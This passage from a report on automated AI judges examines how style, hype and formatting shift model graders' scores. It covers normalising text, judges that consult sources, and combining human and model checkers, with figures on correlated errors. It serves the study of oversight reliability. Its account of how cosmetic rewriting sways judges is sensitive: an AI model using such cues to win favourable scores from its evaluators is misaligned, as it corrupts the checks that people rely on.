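| Style notes from a trained model | 0.50 | 76% | 90% |

Prompting the judges to consider style hardly helped. When a general model gave them notes describing the style and warning against it, hype became less effective, but the effect of harmless style changes nearly doubled, apparently because the judges had started to penalise style instead of ignoring it. Notes from a model trained for the purpose worked best, though that model may have learned to recognise the kinds of rewriting used in this benchmark. A team would need to test it on other text before relying on it.

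Style also affected which ideas a judge would select. When all the ideas changed style, about 5% of the top five and 16% of the top 30 changed. A team that sends only the best-scoring answers to a human reviewer could therefore be choosing partly on style.

### Normalising the text first

Rewriting the text in a standard style removes the cue, so the judge doesn't have to be asked to ignore it. The clearest test is *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which four models graded 224 high school students' solutions to maths problems. Even the best model's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 26% of the solutions. A second person graded 50 of the solutions, and none of their scores differed from the expert's by that much.

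Students write less tidily than language models, so their style might have confused the judges. To test this, the researchers rewrote 72 solutions that the judges had misgraded, putting them in a standard format but keeping the reasoning. The judges' scores were still at least two points off for 64 of them (88.9%) and exactly right for only two, which suggests that style was not the main cause of the errors. The eight improvements may be partly due to chance, because scores selected for being far off tend to be closer on a second grading. The researchers don't report regrading the original solutions for comparison.

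The students' reasoning itself seems to have caused the difficulty. In a review of the worst disagreements for one judge, Gemini 3 Pro, the most common problem was giving the wrong amount of credit for an error, often partial credit for steps with no valid basis. In nearly a third of the cases, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Asking it to verify the solution before scoring raised the share of badly graded solutions from 29% to 35%.

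Gemini did better on solutions written by language models, grading 13% of them badly. This result is encouraging for teams checking AI output, but it also means a judge's record on AI text may not carry over to text by people.

Rewriting responses in a uniform style can still help when style causes the judge's errors. Turning responses into bullet points improved the accuracy of all four safety judges in the study by Eiras and colleagues, though only by one or two responses in 100. A team can first check whether style is the problem by comparing the judge's verdicts on versions of the same text in different styles. If the judge makes the same mistakes in every style, rewriting won't fix them, but it will add cost and may introduce new errors.

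### Judges that consult sources

An automated judge that only reads an answer has to rely on what it learned in training. That probably includes when the Eiffel Tower opened, but not a clinic's current opening hours. Without the relevant fact, the judge has much the same difficulty spotting an error as a crowdworker who doesn't look anything up.

A judge that is given the correct answer only has to compare responses with it. When Ibrahim and colleagues measured the accuracy of warm models, they gave GPT-4o the correct and incorrect answers to each question. Its marks agreed with one human rater's on 90.2% of 235 responses and with another's on 86.0%. A reference helps less when the judge has to assess every step. The judges in RealMath-Eval had a reference solution and a scoring guide but still graded many solutions badly.

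Looking up sources doesn't guarantee a better judgment either. Ji and colleagues compared judges that saw only the research idea with judges that also saw the titles and abstracts of 50 related papers. When the published results for the four general-purpose judges are averaged, adding the papers reduced the score change due to style alone from 0.73 to 0.32. But it also reduced the share of cases in which the stronger idea scored higher, from 54% to 44%.

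One explanation is that the judges gave more ideas the same score. This would make them look less sensitive to style but worse at recognising quality, since a tie counted as a failure. The abstracts may also have been unsuitable, because they could show whether an idea was new but usually not whether its logic was sound. A source that directly settles a claim should be more useful, as it was for the specialists who reviewed AI-supplied evidence in Huang and colleagues' study.

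### When a person and a model miss different errors

Using both a person and a model helps most when they make different mistakes, and they seem to differ in how they respond to formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The models are now old and the sample was small, but the gap suggests that a person could correct for a model's bias toward formatted answers.

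*Judge AI* (2026) found that legally irrelevant sympathy influenced human judges but not language models deciding legal cases. However, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. If that difference holds, a model might wrongly mark down a correct and properly cautious claim that a person would accept.

People and AI judges are more likely to make the same mistakes when neither has the relevant fact, or when the answer leaves something out. Park and colleagues found that both people and an AI judge often missed omissions. People may also copy a model's mistakes if they see its reasoning first, as many seem to have done in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, so it is better for people to record a verdict before seeing the model's.

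Adding a second model as a judge may help less than adding a person. Lukassen and colleagues found that prompts that changed the verdicts of ordinary language models also tended to change those of the decision models, with a correlation of 0.95. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that combining models from different families did not make their errors independent when they shared a prompt.

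Suppose a person catches 60% of errors, a model catches 70%, and each wrongly flags 10% of true claims. The team investigates any claim that either flags. The table compares the results when the person's and the model's mistakes are independent with the results when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

| Check | Errors flagged | True claims flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
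| Model alone | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
| Both, independent mistakes | 88% | 19% | 2.05 |
| Both, correlated mistakes | 77% | 14.5% | 1.79 |

If their mistakes are independent, the pair tells true claims from false ones better than either could alone. If their mistakes are correlated, the pair still catches more errors than the model does, but it is no better at telling true claims from false ones. Telling the model to flag claims at a lower level of doubt could have achieved about the same result.

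A team can test which case is closer to its own by having both separately check the same 200 planted errors. At the catch rates above, the two should miss about 24 of the same errors if their mistakes are independent, and about 46 if the correlation is 0.5.
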